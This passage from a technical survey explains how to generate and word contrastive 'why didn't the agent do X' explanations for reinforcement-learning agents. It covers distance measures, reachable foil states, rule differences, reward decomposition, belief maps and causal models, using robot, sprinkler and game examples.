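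Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on units, and it steers the search away from unusual combinations of feature values. But it can make answers longer, because changing two features can give a smaller distance than changing one. In the same example, lowering the battery alone by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.67, compared with 1.05 for changing both features together as they usually vary. The measure also requires numerical features, and it fails if one feature can be calculated exactly from the others, as charge left can be from charge used, because Σ then has no inverse.

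Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* that, with Euclidean distance and a simple linear model, the likely counterfactuals can all lie in a region with almost no data. They blame the usual approach of defining a counterfactual only by its closeness to the actual case. They instead treat the actual case and the counterfactual as two draws from the same data, with a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how similar they should be.

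Before the desired output enters the calculation, the most likely counterfactual to a case x is then μ + α(x − μ), where μ is the average case. If the average battery level is 60% and α is 0.8, the search for a comparison with a robot at 40% centres on 44%. This pull towards the average keeps suggestions for loan applicants realistic, but it suits why-not questions less well. People tend to ask those about unusual situations, where the comparison may include changes that only make the state more typical. It seems better to rule out impossible states and otherwise stay close to the actual one.

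### Evidence that the measures often agree

Different measures of distance can agree much more than they did in the robot example. Brughmans and colleagues tested ten ways of generating counterfactuals on 40 datasets, with two kinds of model and 200 cases per dataset, for a total of 160,000 attempts at an explanation. For each case, they ranked the ten methods by how close their counterfactuals were to it, using each of four measures: Manhattan and Euclidean distance, each with two kinds of scaling. The correlations between the four rankings ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, and the researchers concluded that their choice of measure had made little difference. The correlations with a ranking by number of changed features were lower, between 0.76 and 0.85.

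This is good evidence that developers needn't worry much about which scaled measure they use to compare methods. All four measures were scaled, so it isn't evidence about raw Euclidean distance.

We also can't tell from the correlations whether the measures give the same nearest neighbour for a given case. One method can come out closer than another on every measure even if each measure would give a different nearest case. Two of the ten methods simply return the nearest training case with another output, and they differ mainly in whether they divide by the range or by the standard deviation. Each ranked significantly better than the other when distances were scaled its own way. The scaling must therefore sometimes have changed which case was nearest, and a why-not answer depends on which case that is.

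### Closeness counted in actions

All these measures compare two lists of numbers. An agent's states are also connected by its actions, and two states with similar features may be many actions apart. Gajcin and Dusparic give an example from chess, in which someone asks what position would make c4 to c8 the best move. A search method designed for ordinary datasets returns a position that looks very similar to the actual one, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. This happens easily in chess because pawns never move backwards and captured pieces don't return. In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview about this work, Gajcin warned that ignoring the sequence of actions could produce misleading explanations, which suggest similar situations that can't be reached.

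*Reachability* can itself serve as a distance:

d(s → s′) = the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from s to s′

The distance is infinite if no sequence of actions leads there. The arrow matters because the way back may be longer or impossible.

Suppose the delivery robot uses two percentage points of charge per kilometre. To reach state B (40%, 4 km), it would have to drive back to its charger, charge to 48% and then drive 4 km away, because driving the extra 3 km directly would lower its battery to 34%. If it drives away from the charger, it reaches (36%, 3 km) after 2 km and recharges there. If it stays near the charger, its battery falls to 34% after 3 km of driving. Measured by driving distance, the nearest foil state is therefore (36%, 3 km), and the reason is the distance to the charger. With range scaling, (34%, 1 km) is much nearer, at 0.06 against 0.20, and the reason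 is the battery.

In a small task, reachability takes little computation. StackBot has 10,368 states and six actions, so a program can find the distances from any state by following at most 62,208 transitions. In tasks with many features, Gajcin and Dusparic expect an exhaustive search to require too much computation to be practical, and the system would have to estimate the distances.

Gajcin and colleagues describe RACCER, a method that two of them had developed earlier to search for reachable foil states. It scores each candidate on three criteria:

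- Reachability is the number of actions between the actual state and the candidate, and fewer is better.
- Fidelity is how likely the agent is to take those actions under its own policy. This is a different use of the word from the agreement between a surrogate tree and an agent.
- Stochastic uncertainty is the risk that the same actions lead somewhere else, because chance plays a part in the task.

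RACCER would probably reject state A (30%, 1 km). To get there by driving around, the robot would have to depart from its usual behavior of returning to the charger once its battery is below 35%. The criterion keeps the comparison close to what the agent actually does, but it can exclude a state that would show the battery threshold clearly.

RACCER has three versions. Two look ahead from the actual state to find what could still change the decision. One of these uses a tree search to try out sequences of actions, while the other, RACCER-Advance, uses an evolutionary method that mixes and mutates the best sequences. The third version, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and looks for other actions the agent could have taken since then, to find what would have had to happen differently.

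These versions are the three slow methods in the bike-sharing test of their software library, EARL. The fast neural network in that test is GANterfactual-RL, which does not account for how the agent would reach a foil state.

| Method | Average time per decision | States that obey the task's basic rules | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond, after half a day or more of training | 82% | 69% |
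| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The 100% scores were expected, because RACCER takes its states from the simulator, which follows those rules. The figures for changed features are more informative. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features in a state. People rent and return bikes all over the network during each action, so a state a few actions away may differ in many ways unrelated to the agent's choice. Comparing the rules for the two states is more important in such cases, because it can remove the irrelevant differences.

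The test doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, since the network and RACCER also search in completely different ways. All four methods scored between 0.56 and 0.57 on a measure of overall feature similarity. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users, and it would take experiments to find out whether people learn more from close cases or from plausible ones.

A foil state has to be reachable from the present one if the user wants advice, because they need a state they can bring about. A user who instead wants to know what made the difference to the agent's choice can learn from a state that the agent could only have reached from another starting point, just as a doctor can learn from comparing two patients although neither will turn into the other.

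Including states that can never occur is more doubtful. Elashkin and Grumberg do so on purpose, to test an agent's behaviour in situations it wouldn't normally meet, which is useful for finding faults. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states can never occur. In these, the passenger is already waiting at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else. But an agent that learned by driving around has never encountered these states, so its actions there may be arbitrary and a poor basis for explaining its normal behaviour.

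### Choosing a measure and testing the answer

No measure is best for every task, but developers can choose one in a sensible order:

1. Decide whether to count features or actions. Reachability suits users who want advice about changing what the agent does. For other why-not questions, a distance between features is usually enough, provided the system leaves out states that can't occur.
2. Sort the features by type. Treat codes without an order as categories, measure angles and clock times around the circle, separate special codes from real numbers, and take logarithms of counts that vary over several powers of ten.
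3. Ask someone who knows the task how large a change in one feature is as serious as a given change in another, and set the divisors accordingly. If nobody can say, divide by the standard deviation or the MAD over the states that the agent visits, and check that no divisor is zero.
4. Add the scaled differences without squaring them, plus a fixed amount for each changed category. Mahalanobis distance is worth considering if most features are numerical and strongly correlated, as they may be in the HIV task.
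5. Fix the measure before looking at the answers. A developer who tries several measures and keeps the one with the most reassuring answers could make a badly trained agent look reasonable.

The system should then check whether the answer depends on the measure. It can repeat the search with two or three other reasonable measures and compare the resulting rules. The foil states may differ without changing the answer, as long as they fall under the same rule. Raw distance between features in different units shouldn't be one of the measures, since its result depends on the units.

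With two features, the test depends only on w, the number of percentage points of charge that count as much as one kilometre. State A is 10 points from the actual state and state B is 3w points away, so B is nearer if w is less than about 3.3. Range scaling sets w at 10, so A is nearer and the battery is the reason. The robot uses two points of charge per kilometre, which suggests a w of 2, so B is nearer and the charger is the reason. Both values are defensible, so the answer fails the test, and the system should give both reasons, as it would for a tie.

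With more features, the system can multiply each divisor by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, repeat the search a thousand times and count how often the search returns each rule. If the search returns the same rule nearly every time, the system can give that rule as the only reason. For StackBot, this takes about ten million distance calculations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

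## Turning two rules into one answer

After the search, a system has one rule for the actual state and one for the foil state, but the user asked for a reason. PolicyExplainer shows both rules in a flowchart when the user asks a why-not question by dragging the mouse from the agent's action to another. Mishra and colleagues adapted the flowchart from an earlier way of drawing search queries, in which conditions joined by "and" lie along one path and an "or" makes the path fork. PolicyExplainer instead uses the fork to contrast the two actions. The thickness of each band shows how many states meet the conditions up to that point.

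The user can see where the two rules differ, but some differences may be irrelevant to the agent's choice. A program can identify which ones are relevant by comparing the rules with the actual state.

### Computing the difference

Suppose an agent controls a garden sprinkler and decides every evening whether to water. One evening it waits, and the gardener asks why it didn't water. The system finds a foil state and reads these two rules from the surrogate tree.

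| Feature | Actual state | Rule for waiting | Rule for watering | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the tank | 80% | 10% or more | 10% or more | Shared |
| Soil moisture | 25% | Under 30% | Under 30% | Shared |
| Chance of rain | 70% | 50% or more | Under 50% | Conflicting |
| Wind | 12 km/h | No condition | Under 30 km/h | In one rule only |

The wind was already below 30 km/h, so it can't be why the agent didn't water. Comparing only the rules would still give two differences, rain and wind. The wind appears in just one rule because the tree tests it only when rain is unlikely.

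The program should therefore keep only those conditions of the foil rule that the actual state fails:

D = {c in the foil rule : the actual state does not meet c}

Here D contains only the chance of rain, and the answer is "It didn't water because the chance of rain was 70%. It would have watered if the chance had been under 50%."

If the failed conditions become true and everything else stays the same, the state meets the whole foil rule, so the tree must choose the foil action. Running the agent on the changed state shows whether the agent also chooses that action. D is never empty, because if the state had met every condition, the tree would already have chosen the foil action. The program should remove redundant conditions from the foil rule first. Otherwise, the answer may include a condition that the actual state fails but that doesn't matter.

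Conditions that appear only in the rule for the actual state are left out automatically. When the delivery robot at (40%, 1 km) is compared with state A (30%, 1 km), the rule for delivering requires the charger to be less than 3 km away, but the rule for recharging at A has no charger condition, so only the battery condition remains. The test also works when two ranges overlap. If one rule allowed soil moisture of 10% to 30% and the other anything under 20%, a garden at 15% would meet both conditions, while one at 25% would fail the second.

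The same two rules can give a different answer in another state. If the wind had been 40 km/h, the state would have failed both the rain and wind conditions. Either failure is enough to make the agent wait, but both conditions must be met before it waters, so the answer must join them with "and".

The foil trees of van der Waa and colleagues compute the difference between the two paths without using the actual values. For the sprinkler, the resulting answer would be that both the rain and the wind should be lower, even though the wind was already low enough.

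Foil rules can also be chosen by counting the conditions that fail. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) look for the rules with the fewest failed conditions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. Under one rule, the bank would lend to someone over 25 who asked for no more than 5,000. Under another, it would lend to a clerk with a car. The applicant fails two conditions of each rule, so the explanation includes both rules.

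Like a count of changed features, this count ignores the size of each change. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) first ranks stored cases with the other outcome by similarity, then chooses the rule from those cases that needs the fewest changed conditions. It also returns the case that the rule came from as a concrete example for the user.

### Using a region of nearby states

Hayes and Shah's 2017 system, the forerunner of PolicyExplainer, compares groups of states instead of two single ones. Developers first write a set of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the battery is low". They also supply the words for each predicate when it is true and when it is false. To answer a why-not question, the system then does the following:

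1. It collects all the states within a set distance of the actual one.
2. It separates the states in which the robot takes the foil action from those in which it acts as it did.
3. It describes each state by which predicates are true in it.
4. It looks for the shortest logical formula that is true of one group and false of the other.
5. It puts the result into a template with two parts. One part gives the reason the robot didn't take the foil action, and the other says when it does take it.

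The fourth step is *Boolean minimisation*. The standard procedure, named after Quine and McCluskey, repeatedly merges descriptions that differ in only one predicate. Suppose the delivery robot's predicates are "the battery is low" (under 35%), "the charger is far away" (at least 3 km) and "it is raining". The robot recharges when the battery is low and the charger is near, whether or not it is raining. The descriptions for rain and dry weather differ only in the weather, so they merge into "the battery is low and the charger is near". Merging this with "the battery is low and the charger is far away" leaves "the battery is low". The other recharging states similarly reduce to "the charger is far away". The answer would then be "I didn't recharge because my battery isn't low and my charger isn't far away. I recharge when my battery is low or my charger is far away."

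One of Hayes and Shah's examples is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. When a person asks why it didn't inspect a part, the robot answers that the stock feed signal is off and that it inspects parts when the signal is on. Someone who had suspected the camera would now know to check the feed.

Using a region instead of the single nearest state lets the answer include every reason that applies nearby, so the system doesn't have to break ties. The answer is also less sensitive to the measure of distance, which now decides only which states are in the region, not which one supplies the reason. The second half of the answer describes the robot's behaviour more generally than a single comparison can.

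However, someone has to choose the radius. If it is too small, the region may contain no state with the foil action. If it is too large, the formula may include reasons that apply only in quite different situations, and the answer becomes long. Mishra and colleagues expected Hayes and Shah's method to produce unwieldy sentences even for Taxi, and people who tested both systems rated PolicyExplainer's drawings as easier to understand. A single foil state usually gives a shorter answer, and the user can check it by running the agent once.

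The predicates can also be too coarse. If the developers had defined a low battery as one under 20%, a robot that recharges at 30% and delivers at 40% would have the same description in both states, and no formula could separate the two groups. PolicyExplainer avoids this because the tree sets its own thresholds.

*Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) offers a compromise that works with numerical features. The method first finds a small set of features to change, then finds the widest ranges of those features that lead to the desired outcome. The user learns how far each value can vary, which a single state doesn't show. But one rule may not be enough, because the states with the desired outcome can lie in separate regions. For example, a greenhouse fan that runs below 5 °C to prevent frost and above 28 °C to cool the plants would need two rules.

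### Questions about several agents

With several agents, the number of predicates grows quickly, because each predicate may be true or false for each agent. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts Hayes and Shah's method to teams of robots. In one of its tasks, a flying robot and two ground robots must rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the flying robot and one ground robot, and removing the obstacle takes both ground robots.

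For a why-not question, their program compares the actual state with every recorded state in which the robots took the action in question, not just those in one region. It then looks for the shortest formula that is true of the actual state and false of all the others, and gives that formula as the reason.

The method works poorly when applied directly to teams. Each of the three robots has two predicates per task, one for whether the robot has detected the task and one for whether it has completed it. That makes six per robot, so the formula can draw on 18. Minimisation time grows exponentially with the number of predicates. The answers also include irrelevant details, such as the fire in an answer about the victim, and can omit that a task requires two robots.

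Boggess and colleagues therefore filter the information before minimising. The program uses people's knowledge of the task to keep only the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to the question. For a question about the obstacle, that leaves two robots with two predicates each. With three robots, the filters reduced the time for a why-not answer from 87 milliseconds to under 1. With five robots, the unfiltered method hadn't finished after an hour, while the filtered method took 23 milliseconds. The filtered method took 57 milliseconds for 19 warehouse robots.

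The filters could also remove the real reason. Suppose the ground robots had learned never to touch the obstacle while the fire was burning. Under the task's rules, the fire isn't relevant to removing an obstacle, so the filtered answer couldn't mention it. Unexpected habits like this often prompt why-not questions. A system could guard against this by checking whether the remaining predicates separate the actual state from the other states, and restoring the removed ones if they don't.

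In a sample answer from the paper, two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither detects it. A user might conclude that one robot detecting it would be enough, although the task needs both. The second part of Hayes and Shah's template would prevent this misunderstanding by adding when the robots do remove the obstacle.

### Two cases or two classes

All these methods decide in some way which conditions belong to the difference and which are only background. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define the problem in formal logic. Given two cases with different outcomes, their program looks for three formulas: θ, which describes what is special about the first case, θ′, which does the same for the second, and χ, which describes what they share. The formulas must satisfy

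actual state ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ fact and not foil

foil state ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ foil and not fact

where ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that whatever is on the left guarantees what is on the right. Each line requires the description to be true of its case and to be enough for the outcome. Among all the formulas that qualify, the program chooses those with the smallest total length, and if there is a tie, it makes the shared part as long as possible. Because the shared part counts only once, this moves everything it can out of the difference.

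In an example from the paper, someone asks why one animal is a cat and another is a dog. Neither can fly, so "cannot fly" doesn't belong in the difference, but it may be needed in the shared part to rule out crows.

For the sprinkler, θ is "the chance of rain is 50% or more" and θ′ is "the chance of rain is under 50%". The shared part is "the tank is at least 10% full, the soil moisture is under 30% and the wind is under 30 km/h". The shared part now includes the wind condition because both states meet it, even though it appeared in only one of the tree's rules.

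The result changes if we compare all the evenings when the agent waits with all those when it waters. Geibinger and colleagues treat comparing two classes as a separate problem, in which the formulas must describe every member of each class and nothing else. They call a property a *weak contrast* if every member of one class has it but some members of the other don't. Wind under 30 km/h is a weak contrast between watering and waiting, because the agent never waters in a stronger wind but sometimes waits in one. So the wind is part of the difference between the classes but not between the two evenings. A *strong contrast* is a property that every member of one class has and no member of the other does. A strong contrast for watering requires all four conditions together.

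A smaller example in the paper shows how much the two answers can differ. Three statements can each be true or false. One class contains the cases where exactly two are true, and the other contains those where exactly one is. If only the first two statements are true in one case and only the first is true in another, the cases differ only in the second statement. The classes differ in that at least two statements are true in every case of one class, while at least two are false in every case of the other.

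A why-not question names one state, so it calls for a comparison of cases. PolicyExplainer's "when" answers are closer to comparisons of classes. If an explanation mixes up the two, the gardener might hear about a wind that made no difference that evening, or might conclude that the agent waters whenever rain is unlikely.

If the user has only one case, the program has to choose the other. Geibinger and colleagues distinguish between looking for the smallest change to the actual case and looking for the shortest reasons for both outcomes. In their example, a classifier labels a bird a pelican because it has a pouch under its beak. It would label the bird a seagull if it had no pouch, was small, and had either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. The bird is large, with a white body and webbed feet, so the smallest change is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. The second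 method also makes the wing grey, because the shortest reason for calling a bird a seagull uses the grey wing. For questions about an agent, the smallest change seems better because it stays closer to the situation the user asked about.

This precision takes a lot of computation. Geibinger and colleagues proved that most of these problems belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems. They ran their program on trees three or four tests deep. When a system already has two short rules, checking which conditions the actual state fails takes almost no time, so the full framework is most useful when there are no rules to start from.

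### Wording the answer

A program can find the correct difference between two outcomes and still have its result described wrongly. In one of Geibinger and colleagues' tests, a decision tree classified an iris as versicolor. The program found that the petal width, at most 1.65 cm, separated it from virginica, and put the petal length in the shared part. But Geibinger and colleagues write that the flower would have been virginica if its petals had been longer than 4.75 cm. According to the formulas in their paper, the tree would still have classified it as versicolor if only the petal length had increased.

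A template makes such slips less likely because a program fills in the feature, the actual value and the threshold. Van der Waa and colleagues use templates to spread the answer over a short dialogue. The first answer is only that one measurement of a flower should be smaller and another larger. If the user asks how much, the system gives the thresholds, 0.8 cm and 3.3 cm. For the gardener, a first answer of "rain was too likely" might be enough.

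Templates become awkward when there are many conditions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the explanation instead. The method answers "why" questions, but a system could use it for why-not questions by giving the model the computed difference between the two rules.

One of their tasks is a simulated rescue in 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic saves the victims. Their program follows the current state's path through a surrogate tree and turns each test along it into a short sentence. The language model receives these sentences, the agent's action, a description of the task and three sample explanations by a human expert. One sample list has 32 conditions, most of them about rooms that the engineer or the medic is not in. The expert's explanation uses only one of them, that a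 room to the east contains rubble.

Without the path, the language model tended to supply a plausible reason of its own. GPT-4 usually assumed that the agents were trying to rescue victims, even when they were programmed to explore every room first. Zhang and colleagues tested it on states where both strategies led to the same move. When the agents were exploring, GPT-4 identified their strategy in 90% of cases if it had the path, but never if it had only the current state, or the state and samples of the agent's past behaviour.

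Zhang and colleagues use several safeguards against invented reasons:

- The model receives the features on the path instead of the whole state, so it has fewer irrelevant facts to build a story from.
- The prompt warns that the agent may not be acting optimally, so that the model doesn't make up a good reason for a bad action.
- The prompt corrects assumptions that are wrong for the task, such as that rubble blocks the way.
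- The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action.

Because of the last safeguard, the system leaves some questions unanswered. The trees matched the agents' actions 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task but only 75% of the time in a simple navigation task, where the system would have to leave one action in four unexplained.

Some of the explanations still contained made-up claims, and readers couldn't reliably tell which ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent false statements rather than rely on users to notice them. The study used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may produce fewer false statements, but a fluent false reason is just as hard to spot.

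Their explanations also include guesses about purpose, for example that the engineer is heading for a room to clear its rubble. A path through a tree contains conditions and an action but no purpose. For a why-not question, the system can ask the model to word only the conditions in D, with the actual values and thresholds. A program can then check every feature and number in the sentence against that list, and use a template if they don't match.

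## What a comparison of rules leaves out

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner is correctly told that it drove back because its battery was at 26%, and that it would have carried on cleaning at 30% or more. The owner now knows where the robot switches actions, but not what it stood to lose by carrying on, how close the decision was, or why it learned to switch at 30% and not at 20%. Other methods can supply this information, but most need something that a list of states and actions doesn't contain, such as a simulator, the agent's Q-values or a record of its training.

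### What the agent expects to happen

The owner can't tell from the rules alone whether the 30% threshold is sensible or far too cautious. Hayes and Shah's method has this weakness too. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* that it shows which actions go with which states but doesn't explain the actions in terms of rewards or later events.

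Their own method simulates what the agent does and what the user had in mind, and compares the results. In their example, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal in the top right corner while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, when it could go right until it hits a wall and then up. The method works like this:

1. It turns the foil into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named: Q_f = Q_t + Q_I, where Q_t is the agent's own Q-value and Q_I is the bonus.
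2. It multiplies the bonus by a weight, exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the actual state. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy.
3. It runs both policies through a model of the environment for a set number of steps.
4. It translates the states and results into concepts that people have defined beforehand, such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap".
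5. It reports the outcomes that occur under one policy but not under the other.

The setting σ determines how long the foil lasts, which a why-not question usually doesn't specify. A robot vacuum cleaner may get home safely if it delays its return by one minute but run out of battery if it delays by 20. An answer about consequences should therefore include how long the simulated robot kept cleaning.

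The method needs a model of how actions change the state. If there isn't one, developers have to train one, and its errors will affect the answer. They also have to define the concepts and train programs to recognise them. Van der Waa and colleagues had yet to test whether the simulations would need too much computation in tasks with many states.

In AXIS, a newer system, a language model chooses which simulations to run and then writes the answer. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes an example in which a user asks why a vehicle changed lanes. In one simulation, the vehicle stayed in its lane and had to slow down sharply because another vehicle merged in front of it. In a second simulation, the other vehicle didn't merge, and the first one stayed in its lane without losing speed. The answer therefore covers both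 readings of "why not": what would have happened if the vehicle had stayed in its lane, and what would have had to be different for it to stay. The simulations made the explanations more accurate for every language model tested.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

A simulation shows what would happen, but not how much weight the agent gives each event. A Q-value includes those weights but combines everything into one number. As *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) points out, comparing two Q-values shows how much the agent prefers one action, but not which rewards and penalties account for the preference.

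*Reward decomposition* keeps the costs and benefits apart. Developers divide the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. At a quarter past ten, the vacuum cleaner's Q-values were 34 for driving back and −12 for carrying on. They might split like this:

| Action | Points for cleaning | Points lost to a flat battery | Total |
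|---|---|---|---|
| Drive back | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Carry on cleaning | 36 | −48 | −12 |
| Difference | −2 | +48 | +46 |

The robot gives up two points of cleaning to avoid an expected loss of 48. If the owner knows that 26% is plenty for the trip home, the −48 shows that the robot has greatly overestimated the danger. The owner couldn't have learned this from the rules, and the total of −12 is only weak evidence of it.

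*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison for an agent playing the Atari game Gopher. Compared with moving left and firing, moving left was 0.396 higher in the reward type for the gopher and 0.047 lower in the type for the ground, so the agent preferred to move left because of the gopher.

The main drawback is that developers have to plan ahead. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they must split the reward before the agent starts learning. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a learning algorithm, drQ, that then updates each part separately. An agent that learned from a single total has no parts to show, and a reward given only for winning can't be usefully split.

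### Mapping the states the agent expects

Even a split Q-value doesn't show where the agent expects to go. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, have the agent keep a *belief map* for every action in every state. The map, H(s, a), records how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The agent updates it whenever it updates a Q-value:

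Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action. Both updates have the same form, so multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. The vacuum cleaner's map for carrying on cleaning might contain 36 visits that each clean a square metre and 0.96 visits that end with a flat battery. With rewards of 1 and −50, the Q-value is 36 − 48 = −12.

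To answer a contrastive question, Yau and colleagues subtract one action's map from the other's. In one Taxi state, this showed that the best and second-best actions belonged to two equally good plans. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

A belief map can also reveal an agent's false expectations. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its belief map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often drawing a card would lead to going bust. A simulation would not show this error, because it draws cards with the real odds regardless of what the agent had learned to expect.

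Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover these expectations from Q-values after training. Suppose two routes from the same state both end in a reward of 2. The Q-value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so you can't infer the route from it. Developers therefore have to record the maps during training. The proof doesn't rule out running the finished agent in a simulator to see which route it takes.

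Belief maps take up a lot of memory. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so there are 3,000 maps with 3,000 entries each, or 9 million numbers. StackBot would need almost 3.9 billion. A neural network can approximate the maps, but then they may no longer match the Q-values. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems. For larger ones, they suggest mapping concepts instead of states, so that a chess program could explain a move as one expected to lead to a pinned knight.

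### Causes and goals

A feature in a surrogate tree's rule may only be correlated with the real cause of the agent's decision. Suppose a sprinkler agent decides purely by soil moisture, but in the listed states the soil was dry on every day above 25 °C and moist on all other days. A tree could test the temperature and still match the agent's decision in every listed state. The gardener would conclude that the agent waters because of the heat. Running the agent again with only the temperature changed would reveal the mistake, because its decision would stay the same.

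That test shows what changes the agent's action, but not whether the action achieves anything. Another sprinkler agent might really respond to temperature, because hot days and dry soil always came together in its training. It would pass the test, but it would also water soaked soil on a hot day after a storm. The gardener might still conclude from the test that temperature is a sensible guide to watering.

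*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds the effects of actions by using an *action influence model*. A person first draws a graph with arrows showing which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with an action. In the paper's simplified version of StarCraft II, building a supply depot increases the number of depots. The numbers of depots and barracks affect how many units the agent gains when it trains marines. Having more units allows the agent to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings, which brings reward. While the agent learns, a program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

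Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards and looks for differences between the two chains. It also uses the model to calculate how many depots there would have to be for barracks to be the better choice. That number is three, and the agent has one. The program answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A comparison of rules might have given the number of depots, but not the goal.

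The method depends on the quality of its graph, which people have to supply. Madumal and colleagues also assumed linear effects among the game's nine variables, and their model couldn't accurately handle agents with continuous actions, such as motor forces.

A more basic problem is that the equations describe the environment, not the policy. Madumal and colleagues themselves wrote in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such a model shows why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. A badly trained agent might build depots at every opportunity, and the model could still be used to give a good reason for each one.

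Their solution was to keep only the conditions from a surrogate tree that lie on the causal chain of the action. This removes irrelevant details, but it could also hide a fault. For the agent that waters by temperature, if the graph has no arrow from temperature to the plants' health, the program would delete the one condition that switches the action. It would be safer to keep such a condition and tell the gardener that it has no known effect on the goal.

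A rule for a single moment also leaves out later actions that the current one makes possible. Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of StarCraft agents from 30 people and found that the explanations often mentioned such actions. Someone might say that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the later action from the agent's recent states and actions. In one of their examples, the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the 18 units it needs, and having more will let it attack.

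### How strongly the agent prefers its action

Suppose two delivery robots have the same policy, but the second loses 50 points if a parcel is late. Both are at (40%, 1 km) and set off to deliver.

| Robot | Q-value of delivering | Q-value of recharging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for late parcels | 20.1 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| 50-point penalty | 20.1 | −30.0 | 50.1 |

Both operators get the same answer, that the robot would have recharged if the charger had been at least 3 km away. The first operator may wrongly conclude that recharging would have been a mistake. The second may send the robot to its charger as a precaution, without realising how much worse that choice is.

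If the agent has Q-values, a system can show them with almost no extra computation, as PolicyExplainer does. But the gap between two actions' Q-values is hard to interpret without a scale. A gap of 0.1 is small if a delivery is worth about 20 points, but large if all the Q-values in a task lie within 0.2 of each other. Q-values are also estimates. If they are typically wrong by a whole point, a gap of 0.1 isn't evidence that one action is better, and the best answer may be that either action would have done about as well.

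Many agents learn probabilities for their actions and have no Q-values. Rachum and colleagues propose two measures for them. One is the probability of the fact minus the probability of the foil in the same state. The other compares the same action in two states:

m(π) = π(a | s) − π(a | s′)

This suits a comparison between the actual state s and a foil state s′. If the probability of delivering falls from 51% in s to 49% in s′, m is 0.02. If it falls from 99% to 1%, m is 0.98. A tree that records only the more likely action would give the same two rules in both cases.

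Action probabilities don't show how much more reward one action would earn than another. An agent may choose one action 99% of the time even though the other would earn almost as much.

### Why the agent learned the condition

The rules for StackBot show that it picks up a box only when it is holding nothing, but they don't show that its team trained it to be cautious. A user could easily mistake this design choice for a fault. In other cases, a user may assume that someone intended a habit the agent learned by accident.

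In a March 2026 paper, Rachum and colleagues propose expressing a habit as a number that can be calculated from the policy, then asking what raised that number during training. They demonstrate the first step with a simulated car. They picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up leads to a crash within two time steps, and averaged the probabilities that the agent would take the action that leads to the crash.

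The training history suggests where the habit came from. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37, then to 0.85 by four million steps. The agent then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for crashing. Comparing rules might show how large a gap in traffic makes the agent speed up, but it wouldn't show this trade-off.

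Rachum and colleagues would adapt a method from *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) to find out which experiences were responsible. For each recorded experience, the method compares the direction in which the experience pushed the network's weights with the direction that would make the action more likely. If the two agree, the experience strengthened the agent's tendency to take that action. For a why-not question, the second direction could be the one that would increase the probability of the fact minus that of the foil. Rachum and colleagues analysed how this would work but didn't build it.

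The method covers only one round of training at a time. An experience may also change what the agent does next, and therefore which data it collects in later rounds. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that this makes it ambiguous what would have happened without a given experience. The answer may depend on whether we keep the later data as it was or let the agent collect new data, whereas there is only one answer when the training data is fixed.

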